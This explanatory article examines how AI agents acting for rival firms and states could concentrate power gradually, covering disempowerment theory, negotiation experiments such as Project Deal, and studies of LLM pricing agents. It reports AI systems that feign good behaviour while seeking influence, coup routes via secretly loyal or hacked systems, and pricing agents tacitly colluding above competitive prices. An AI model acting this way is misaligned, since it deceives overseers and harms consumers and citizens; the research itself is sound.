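# How AI agents acting for rival firms and states could concentrate power without a takeover

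## The claim, its terms and its origins

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on someone's behalf, for example by buying, setting prices or negotiating. Companies and governments adopt them mostly to cut costs and work faster. Some researchers argue that many such agents, each serving its own company, government or person, could together shift economic and political power into few hands without any single system or group seizing control. These researchers draw on sociology, economics and political science, and developed the argument in its present form between 2019 and 2025.

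An invented country has three supermarket chains. Each chain gives its purchasing to agents, which haggle with thousands of growers at once, and food gets cheaper. The largest chain can pay for better models and more computing time, so every season it gets slightly better terms than the other two. A bank gives its small-business lending to an agent that makes fewer bad loans than its staff did. The ministry of social affairs has too few caseworkers and a backlog of claims, so it lets an agent decide the routine claims. All of these decisions are sensible, and most customers and claimants are happy with them. Ten years later, one chain buys most of the country's food, and the remaining growers have nowhere else to sell. The ministry no longer employs the caseworkers who used to notice when a rule went wrong, and who could object, stall or leak. Two suppliers provide the models behind nearly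 all the agents. A handful of companies pay a large part of the country's taxes, and ministers call them before drafting a bill. Nobody plotted any of this, and elections still take place, but far fewer people can now affect what happens.

### Agents, principals and power

An agent's principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, distinguishes delegated agents from autonomous ones. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer has that developer as its principal and remains answerable to them, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself has no principal. When one agent passes part of a job to another, the party giving the immediate instruction may not be the ultimate principal.

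Lawyers used the terms "agent" and "principal" long before programmers did, and the terms fit software imperfectly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the legal relationship arises when both sides consent to it, and that the agent must then act only for the principal's benefit. Software does not consent, and whether it serves its principal depends on how its developer built it. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the degree to which an AI system does what a stated party wants. The party has to be stated because a purchasing agent that forces down the prices growers receive may be perfectly aligned with the supermarket and not at all with the growers.

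The usual starting point for defining power is the sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), which defines it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. This deliberately broad definition covers a monopolist who can dictate terms to trading partners, though Weber denied that such a monopolist has authority, by which he meant legitimate command. A big bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel, but that alone does not mean they obey its instructions as legitimate orders. Weber added that the transition from such power to authority is gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

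A later sociologist, Michael Mann, distinguished four sources of power in *The Sources of Social Power*: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning and shared norms. *6 Sources of power*, a set of university notes on Mann's model, describes economic power as the organisation of how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the objects of nature, and military power as the mobilisation of violence. Political power is control of the state. Mann holds that the four are partly independent, so a firm that grows rich does not automatically gain influence over the army or the law, and any claim that wealth will turn into political control needs an explanation of how.

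Mann also distinguishes commanded power from what he calls diffused power, which spreads without anyone giving an order. Markets are a typical case, since people experience their constraints as "impersonal, even natural". The grower in the invented country who accepts a lower price obeys nobody. Most of the shift the argument describes is diffused, so it is hard to see or to blame on anyone. The shift can also accompany rising prosperity. Mann notes that people gain power jointly, by cooperating, as well as over one another. Agents could raise a society's total capacity while leaving most of its members with less say over its use.

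Concentration of power means a shift of power towards fewer people or organisations. It is a matter of degree, and power is already unevenly distributed. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men have a combined wealth of around $1 trillion. But over two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns much more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. Power is entrenched when rivals, voters, courts and new entrants can no longer displace those who hold it. Power can be very concentrated for a while without being entrenched, as it was in many monopolies and governments that later fell.

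### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A firm that merely leads its market sets terms for its suppliers and perhaps its customers. Competitors, regulators and courts can still weaken its position, and its lead doesn't necessarily give it influence over government.

Power in the hands of a few people is a much larger change than one company dominating a software market. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a case extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power severely disempowers a majority of people, and the new order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A dominant software company meets the first of these conditions at most.

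Humans as a whole, including the agents' owners, could also lose influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. They note that the debate has often focused on power concentrating in a small group of humans, and that much of it could pass to AI systems instead.

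A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, is an event in which a person or system seizes control of an institution. 80,000 Hours describes three ways AI could enable a military coup: commanders could have AI systems built to obey an official instead of the law, someone could plant secret loyalties in the systems, or an attacker could hack many of them at once.

The argument about many agents for many principals is that power could end up in the hands of a few people without anyone seizing it. The other three outcomes are related to this one. Market leadership may be a step towards it, a group that already holds most of the wealth would find a coup easier, and the group might eventually lose control to the systems it relies on. 80,000 Hours expects power grabs, economic forces and the erosion of people's ability to understand events to reinforce one another, and reports that the experts it consulted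 disagree about which matters most. Still, evidence for one outcome is weak evidence for another. For instance, a high market share for one AI supplier does not by itself show that voters have lost any power.

### How the idea developed

The fear that competition might wear away what people care about is older than AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues find it in Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The list included a future where evolutionary development slowly erodes human values. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy" of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people.

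*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) brought the idea into AI safety research. It describes a failure with no villain and no clear moment when it happens. In the first half, Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading a voter, but badly for goals that are not, such as helping that voter work out what kind of society she wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so easily measured goals gain an advantage. Companies pursue profit, police forces pursue fewer reported crimes, and for a time both figures track something worthwhile. Eventually they stop tracking it. The police suppress complaints, and investors own ever more profitable firms while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going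 out with a whimper". The second half adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that helps them gain influence, and stop behaving well when a crisis leaves humans unable to recover.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) shifted attention from AI systems to the process that connects them. "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. An agent-agnostic process reaches the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so stopping one walker can be harder than changing the whole group's mind.

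Critch's main illustration is a story about a "production web". Software that assists managers spreads through every industry because companies without it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster and begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, property, construction and utilities, until the network needs no outside input. Consumers get cheap goods throughout, so a legal system that judges companies by consumer welfare finds no harm to act on. Eventually the network uses up resources that humans need but machines don't. Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating instead of dropping out, and competitive pressure leads to the same outcome each time. He concludes that it is probably necessary both to make each agent care about human survival and to weaken the competitive pressure. The stories illustrate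 the mechanism, but how strong the pressure is in a real industry is an empirical question.

Kulveit and colleagues gave the idea its most systematic statement in January 2025. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and economies respond to human action and shape the collective future. They currently satisfy human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
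2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they exert an implicit influence because the systems run on human labour and thought. The implicit influence is easy to miss, since nobody has ever seen it absent.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
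4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively, collecting the rewards and widening the drift.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in others. Economic power can shape regulation, for example, which can generate more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, humans would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Even basic subsistence might become unattainable, and that would be an existential catastrophe.

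The argument depends mostly on the second claim. If institutions serve people chiefly because they need them, replacing people removes the main reason for good behaviour. Automation is less of a threat if constitutions, habits and elections do more to keep institutions serving people than the authors allow. The authors also distinguish a milder, relative form of disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks. They argue mainly from history and incentives, and ask for measurements that would test their claims, such as an AI share of GDP counted separately from labour and capital. Tom Davidson is among the paper's critics.

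A month later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogued what can go wrong when many agents interact. The report has more than forty authors, including Kulveit. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete, as in a market, may collude. Seven factors make these failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new openings for attack. The report described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare at the time, though some were already trading million-dollar assets.

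The report does not list concentration of power among its failure modes. The nearest item, listed under ethical implications, is agentic inequality, meaning differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents or from differences in the agents' quality and number. By its own account, the report almost entirely leaves out the possible benefits of many interacting agents, including more decentralised technology and more widely shared gains. Because it was written to catalogue dangers, it does not show how often the benign case occurs.

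### The argument in five premises

None of these works presents the argument for concentration in steps that a reader can check. The five premises below are a reconstruction from them, and no author has endorsed all five.

1. *Agents bring unequal gains.* A principal with better agents, or more of them, gets more done than one with worse agents or none. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies already use some models that they have not released to the public.
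2. *The gains accumulate instead of being competed away.* In most markets rivals copy a good idea and the advantage fades. The argument needs a reason why this time it would last. History offers examples against it: Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who recalls that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.
3. *Those in power need fewer people's cooperation.* The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, by 80,000 Hours' figures. Large undertakings have always required leaders to persuade, pay or at least not outrage a great many people. Agents could remove much of that need.
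4. *Gains in one domain buy gains in others.* Without this step, Mann's partly independent sources of power would check each other. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm with market power can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it.
5. *The result is hard to reverse.* Stead and Hobbs list several ways in which this could happen. Loyal AI systems could free a leader from dependence on generals or senior officials, a lead in AI could reinforce itself until no rival can mount a challenge, and a society could come to depend on systems that it cannot switch off.

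The conclusion changes depending on which premise fails. If competitors quickly copy the leader's agents, the unequal gains give the leader only a head start. If wealth does not convert into political influence, the result may be a very rich company under a government that can still tax it or break it up. If only irreversibility fails and every other premise holds, power does concentrate, but an election or a court can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophe scenarios, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available means of correction fail.

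### Why the agents need not disobey

The five premises can all hold even if every AI system obeys its principal. Obedience may even make matters worse. An agent that faithfully serves a large buyer gets that buyer better terms, and one that faithfully serves a ministry replaces officials who might have refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues write that economies and states can stop serving human interests even if every AI system in them pursues exactly the goals it was given. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals want incompatible things.

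Authors disagree about how far the problem depends on AI systems disobeying their operators. Christiano presented his two scenarios as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if developers cannot build systems that try to do what their operators want. On that view, disobedience or something close to it is the underlying cause. Critch takes an intermediate position. He stresses competition, but the companies in his story pursue opaque objectives shaped by training, and their own boards become unsure whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.

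A natural objection to the claim that obedient agents could lead to disaster is that a capable and honest AI adviser would warn its government of the catastrophe. The states that matter most are also few enough to bargain with each other, they regulate companies for far less serious reasons, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. However, each step may be too small to prompt a warning, leaders may rely on AI systems for tasks the systems can't do well, and a state that hears the warning may still not dare to stop unless others do too.

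The reply is most persuasive for risks such as extinction, where everyone stands to lose. It is less persuasive for concentration of power, because those who gain from it have no reason to stop it, and an agent aligned with them would help them continue. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful. It observes that most of today's powerful people could themselves lose out to a rival, so nearly everyone has an interest in preventing concentration, although fast progress or deliberate deception might keep them from seeing that in time.

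## How stronger agents win better terms for those they represent

Bargaining is the easiest place to test whether some agents win more for their principals than others, because the price shows who did better. Suppose a grower would sell a pallet of tomatoes for anything above $60, and a supermarket would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $40 between the two limits is the surplus they divide. At $80 they share it equally, and at $70 the supermarket gets three quarters. Each side knows its own limit but has to guess the other's.

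The supermarket and the grower now leave the haggling to agents. The supermarket's agent opens with a lower bid, guesses the grower's limit more accurately and waits longer before it concedes, so the price settles at $70. The grower's agent reports a sale at $10 above his limit. Both agents did what their principals asked, and the grower has no reason to complain, since he never learns that the supermarket would have paid $100 or what a better agent would have got for him. The supermarket makes the same gain on every pallet it buys from growers with weak agents, and those growers also see only an acceptable sale.

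### Availability, quality and quantity

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways one principal can be better equipped than another. One is availability, which is whether someone can use an agent at all. That depends on whether agents are offered and legal where they live, and on price, language and digital skills. Some people also choose not to use one.

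An agent's quality covers how well it reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which tools and data it can use, and how it tends to behave. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality, because an agent without access to outside systems can advise but not act. Behaviour is harder to rank, since aggression may help an agent in a negotiation but harm it in customer service.

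Quantity is the number of agents a principal can run at once. A supermarket with a thousand agents can ask every grower for a quote in the same minute. The returns from adding agents fall off sharply when the agents are nearly identical, because their work overlaps. Several limited agents that differ from each other can outperform a single better one.

A better tool makes its user more productive, but the user's time still limits what the tool can achieve. An accountant with a faster spreadsheet still has to go through each client's books. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce. Unlike spreadsheets, agents also compete directly with each other. A firm's new negotiating agent can reduce what its supplier's agent gets.

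Rich people and large firms have always been able to hire better lawyers and brokers. AI agents lower the cost of negotiating, which makes it worth bargaining over things that nobody would have paid a negotiator to handle. In 2022, Walmart began using an automated platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts. Human negotiators could not feasibly have handled these contracts one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025).

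### Project Deal

The most direct evidence comes from *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In December 2025, the company ran a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform, and no human could step in or approve a deal. In the market whose deals the employees later honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

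That market was one of four run in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned how the markets differed and which one was real only after answering a survey. Because the models were assigned at random, Anthropic could compare how the same person did with each model and how much the same object sold for.

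| Outcome | Difference with the stronger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. The stronger model was worth about a fifth of the median price to a seller or a buyer. In one case, a seller got $65 for a broken folding bike with Opus and $38 for the same bike from the same buyer with Haiku.

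The models were assigned at random, but which deals went through was not random. If Opus was also better at finding keen buyers, the price estimates reflect skill at searching as well as haggling. Anthropic warns that the estimates might therefore overstate the effect, though either skill would presumably benefit a seller.

The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred Haiku's results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

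This evidence is thinner than the evidence on prices. A split of 17 to 11 could reflect chance or a real preference, and 28 people are too few to tell which. The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other". If its ends stood for buyer and seller, the losses of weak buyers and weak sellers would partly cancel out in the average. On the other hand, the participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, a comparison ordinary customers never get.

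Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounts for almost all of the gap. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

The participants were volunteers from a company that builds such agents, and they traded household goods with colleagues using money the company had given them. They had little reason to manipulate each other's agents, and one asked his agent to come across as nice and not as a haggler. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of model can affect real prices. It doesn't show how large the effect would be between a large buyer and a small supplier, and a week is too short to tell whether the same people would keep losing.

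### What other experiments found

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar pattern in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where nine models bought from and sold to each other in simulated negotiations over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure what a weak agent costs its principal, they compared a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weak ones, GPT-3.5 and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen series, on the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average than a strong seller facing the same buyer, and weak buyers paid about 2% more than a strong buyer. Since the seller's costs stay the same, a 9.5% lower price reduces profit by a larger percentage.

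The seller's choice of model mattered much more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when the buyer used GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when the seller used GPT-3.5. If that holds outside the simulation, a shopper with a weak agent would lose little, but a small supplier with a weak agent could lose more when selling to a large company. Some losses were simple mistakes. One of the small Qwen models exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases, and some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when asked and then paid more than the list price.

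*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a later study with newer models, found that a more capable agent does not always get better terms. It had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times. Within one developer's range, the better model got better terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the surplus when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept only about 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. But Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, kept just 27% when it sold to the best models of the other two companies. A principal who picks an agent by its general test scores may therefore pick a poor negotiator.

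The split depended most on a line in each agent's prompt stating how much value its side lost with every round of delay. Both agents knew both figures. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. Swapping the models changed the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points. Bargaining theory predicts the direction of the patience effect, since whoever loses less by waiting can hold out for more. A principal can tell an agent to act more patiently than the principal really is, and Liang and Xu treat this as a free choice. Outside a simulation, though, the other side has to believe it, and a grower with a ripe crop can't wait the way a supermarket can, whichever agents they use.

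How well people instruct their agents can affect the terms they get, even if everyone uses the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and analysed about 120,000 negotiations between them. Agents with warm, friendly instructions closed more deals, while dominant ones claimed more of the value in the deals they did close. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work.

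In the experimental market of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf, and the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, although the agents weren't told either. The study calls the ability to get an agent to pursue what one wants "machine fluency" and treats it as a possible new source of inequality.

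These results are in tension with Project Deal's finding that aggressive instructions had no effect. The way the instructions were written may partly explain the difference. Anthropic built its agents' instructions from short interviews with participants, while Vaccaro's competitors wrote, tested and revised their own. On the evidence so far, giving everyone the same model would remove one source of unequal results, but differences in instructions would remain.

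### When better terms concentrate wealth

A better price makes someone richer, but it does not by itself make wealth more concentrated over time. Take two traders who start with equal wealth. One has the better agent and grows at 8% a year, the other at 5%. After *t* years, the first trader's share of their combined wealth is

1.08^*t* / (1.08^*t* + 1.05^*t*).

The faster trader holds 57% of the total after ten years, 70% after thirty and 80% after fifty. After thirty years the slower trader has more than four times what she started with, but only 30% of the total.

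Now suppose that the better agent brings a single gain of 10% in the first year, after which both traders grow at 5%. Their shares settle at about 52 to 48. If one trader instead grows at 8% and the other at 5% for five years, after which both grow at 8%, their shares settle at only about 54 to 46.

Whether better terms work like the first case or the second depends on what the winner does with the gains. Suppose a merchant turns over all her capital once a year and clears 5% on it. If her agent adds three percentage points to her margin and she reinvests everything, her capital grows at 8% a year. If she spends the extra money, it grows no faster than before. To sustain the faster growth, the advantage also has to grow with her business. Saving $2.45 on each item comes to $2.45 million for a company that buys a million items and $24.50 for a household that buys ten, which is one reason to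 expect the gains to go mainly to those who already trade on a large scale.

A principal could lose the gain from a stronger agent in two ways. Its rival can buy the same agent, in which case neither has an advantage over the other and both pay for the upgrade. The developer of the best agent can also charge for it, and if the fee is as high as the saving, the principal is no richer and the money goes to the developer, whose position depends on who controls the models. None of the experiments above let the winners reinvest over several years, so they support the claim that gains are unequal but not that they accumulate.

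### What could close the gap

A firm may be able to bargain well with a cheap agent instead of the largest model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained a model specifically to sell several products to several buyers at once, with profit as its only economic reward. It did as well as or better than general-purpose models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the share of the surplus it won and in pairing buyers with products. But such an agent needs specialized training, which a large seller can afford sooner than its customers can.

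*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained models of different sizes to act as sellers. Training improved the small models, but the larger ones scored higher under both of the main training settings. Cheaper agents close the gap only if they improve faster than expensive ones, so an agent that would have beaten everyone two years ago can still lose to today's best.

Agents could also help customers by comparing prices. A skilled seller gains less from haggling if the buyer already has four other quotes. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested such agents in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, where each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or contractor that met all the requirements at the lowest price. When the search function gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result.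 With a more realistic search they did worse, though the leading models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that anyone can download, did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o in the restaurant market.

When Bansal and colleagues showed customers' agents a hundred search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by about 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, and all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Sellers with more computing power could exploit that by replying faster. These are faults of 2025 models, and the researchers suspect that their market design contributed. But even a flawless comparison agent would do little for customers if the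 sellers' agents had all settled on high prices without an agreement.

Returns to quality could also diminish until the best agent is no longer worth paying for. This seems to have happened already for avoiding blunders. In Liang and Xu's study, negotiations between the weakest models ended in a contract that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made it agree faster but didn't change how the surplus was split.

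Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, put 13 models through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations and found that the leading models close nearly every possible deal but differ in how much of the surplus they win. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents work out early what the other side wants but do not reliably use that knowledge to get better terms, and that opening offers largely determine the outcome. A developer that fixes this weakness first could pull ahead, widening the differences between models.

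Governments could also provide agents to everyone. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones. They base it on the philosopher John Rawls's notion of primary goods, the things people need whatever else they want from life. A state could run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues point to Taiwan's digital public infrastructure as an encouraging precedent, but note that governments have a mixed record with digital services and that relying on a single provider could make it hard for anyone to switch. Nobody has yet tested whether a public agent gets its users better prices. A public agent would set a minimum standard, but a grower with a basic agent could still get worse terms when negotiating with a supermarket that has an excellent one.

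Some advocates of agents would instead issue credentials, so that an agent deals only with others of similar ability. A supermarket that profits from the mismatch would have little reason to join unless the law required it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which discusses both this idea and baseline services, leaves open whether agentic inequality is more troubling than existing kinds. It also argues that agents could do a great deal to reduce online platforms' power over their users.

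People also have to be willing to use an agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with the option of letting an AI agent act for them, advise them or comment on their plans. Groups did best when they could hand over their turns entirely, but only 19% of participants preferred that option, while 44% preferred the adviser and 21% wanted no AI at all. Players who never used the agent to make offers still gained about 22% more than players in games without AI, apparently because other people's agents offered them better trades, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone in a game had access to the same agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about unequal agents, but it shows that people may leave a capable agent unused even when it is free.

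## How pricing agents can keep prices high without an agreement

Sellers earn more when they all keep prices high, which is why competition law forbids them to agree on prices. In tacit collusion, firms hold prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Pricing agents might make this easier, since they can watch rivals' prices all day and respond to a price cut immediately.

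### The temptation to undercut

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Customers prefer cheaper products, but a small price difference doesn't make all of them switch, and some buy nothing if everything is expensive. When each firm picks the price that is best for itself given what the others charge, all four charge 1.33, the competitive price, and each earns 0.08 per period. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05, the monopoly price, and earn 0.20 per period from each. Almost a quarter of customers would then buy nothing, compared with under 2% at the competitive price.

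Four separate firms can also charge 2.05, but each could gain in the short run by cutting its price. A firm that cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 takes enough of their customers to raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Each rival's profit falls to 0.08. If the firms competed for only one period, they would all undercut. But they compete again in the next period, and the rivals can punish the cut by going back to the competitive price, at which every firm earns 0.08. A firm that expects this has to weigh one period of earning 0.34 against many periods of earning 0.08 instead of 0.20.

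The choice depends on how much the firm values later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, which is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth today. Earning 0.20 in every period is worth 0.20 / (1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth 0.34 now plus δ × 0.08 / (1 − δ) later, if the rivals charge the competitive price forever afterwards. Keeping the high price is at least as good when

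δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

In Lee's market the threshold is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, and every firm's discount factor has to meet it. At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price is worth 4.00 and undercutting is worth 1.86. At 0.30, keeping it is worth 0.29 and undercutting is worth 0.37, so the firm undercuts. These figures assume a cut to 1.50. A cut to about 1.60 earns more, roughly 0.355, which raises the threshold to about 0.56.

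Most firms are far more patient than that. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year and changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per period, so impatience can't explain why most markets stay competitive. A likelier obstacle to keeping prices high is that rivals may not notice a price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to this case. With Lee's profits, the threshold rises to 0.70 if rivals notice half of all cuts, and to 0.92 if they notice one in ten.

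The firms must also reach a high price without discussing it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out that the theory describes which outcomes firms can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach. Researchers therefore put pricing agents into simulated markets and watch what they do.

### The first experiments

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let two simple programs set prices and learn by trial and error which prices were profitable. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each possible price in each situation. According to Lee, the programs settled above the competitive price, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, even though they had no way to communicate. Other researchers have since argued that some results of this kind come from programs that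 stopped trying new prices too early. Such programs also need long training before they price well, so they were an unlikely choice for an ordinary shop.

Language models don't need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who first published their study in 2024, gave GPT-4 agents the market's price history and told them to maximise long-run profit. According to Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), two agents set prices for 300 periods, in 21 runs with each of two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. The first prompt warned the agents not to undermine profitability. The second suggested aggressive experiments and pointed out that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and much higher with the first.

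The researchers suspected that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. To test this, they restarted finished runs from an earlier point with a concern about price wars added to an agent's notes, and prices rose. But these experiments used GPT-4, which is long out of date, and two copies of one model with the same instructions and data are about the easiest case for collusion. The 2026 experiments use newer models and make the sellers less alike.

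### Differences in patience, data and number

Keppo and colleagues built their agents on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. The agents had to learn how demand worked from their sales. The researchers varied one thing at a time and ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Increase over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
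|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one that ignores the future | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The price increase was half as large when the agents differed in patience, and two thirds smaller when they had unequal data. The agent that could not see its rival's prices kept charging about 1.60 even when the rival tried higher prices, so the rival undercut it slightly. Prices also stayed low, at 2% to 8% above the competitive level, when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, and those markets never settled.

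Keppo and colleagues' published percentages understate the overcharging in markets with more than two sellers, because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two. The competitive price falls as sellers join, and the same demand formula gives about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column uses these prices instead, and there five sellers still charged about 15% above the competitive price, not 3%. The five never settled on a common price, and their figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price on offer in the last period. Adding a third seller left customers worse off, because three agents settled on a higher price than two had.

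The size of these effects also depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, above even the monopoly price. This markup fell to 36% when the agents had unequal patience and to 42% when they had unequal data. Differences between sellers again weakened collusion, but most of the price increase remained.

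### Different companies' models in one market

Lee set up markets of four firms, each run by Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek, using the cheapest model each company offered. In some markets all four firms used the same model, in others two firms used one model and two used another, and in one every firm used a different model. Lee ran each of the eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time. All agents received the same instructions and saw every firm's prices from the last 20 periods.

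Lee measures collusion by the share of the monopoly rent that the firms capture. The monopoly rent is the extra profit from charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one, here 0.12 per firm. Four Claude firms captured 79% of it, four Gemini firms 72% and four DeepSeek firms 24%. Four GPT firms captured none because their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and drove away so many customers that the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

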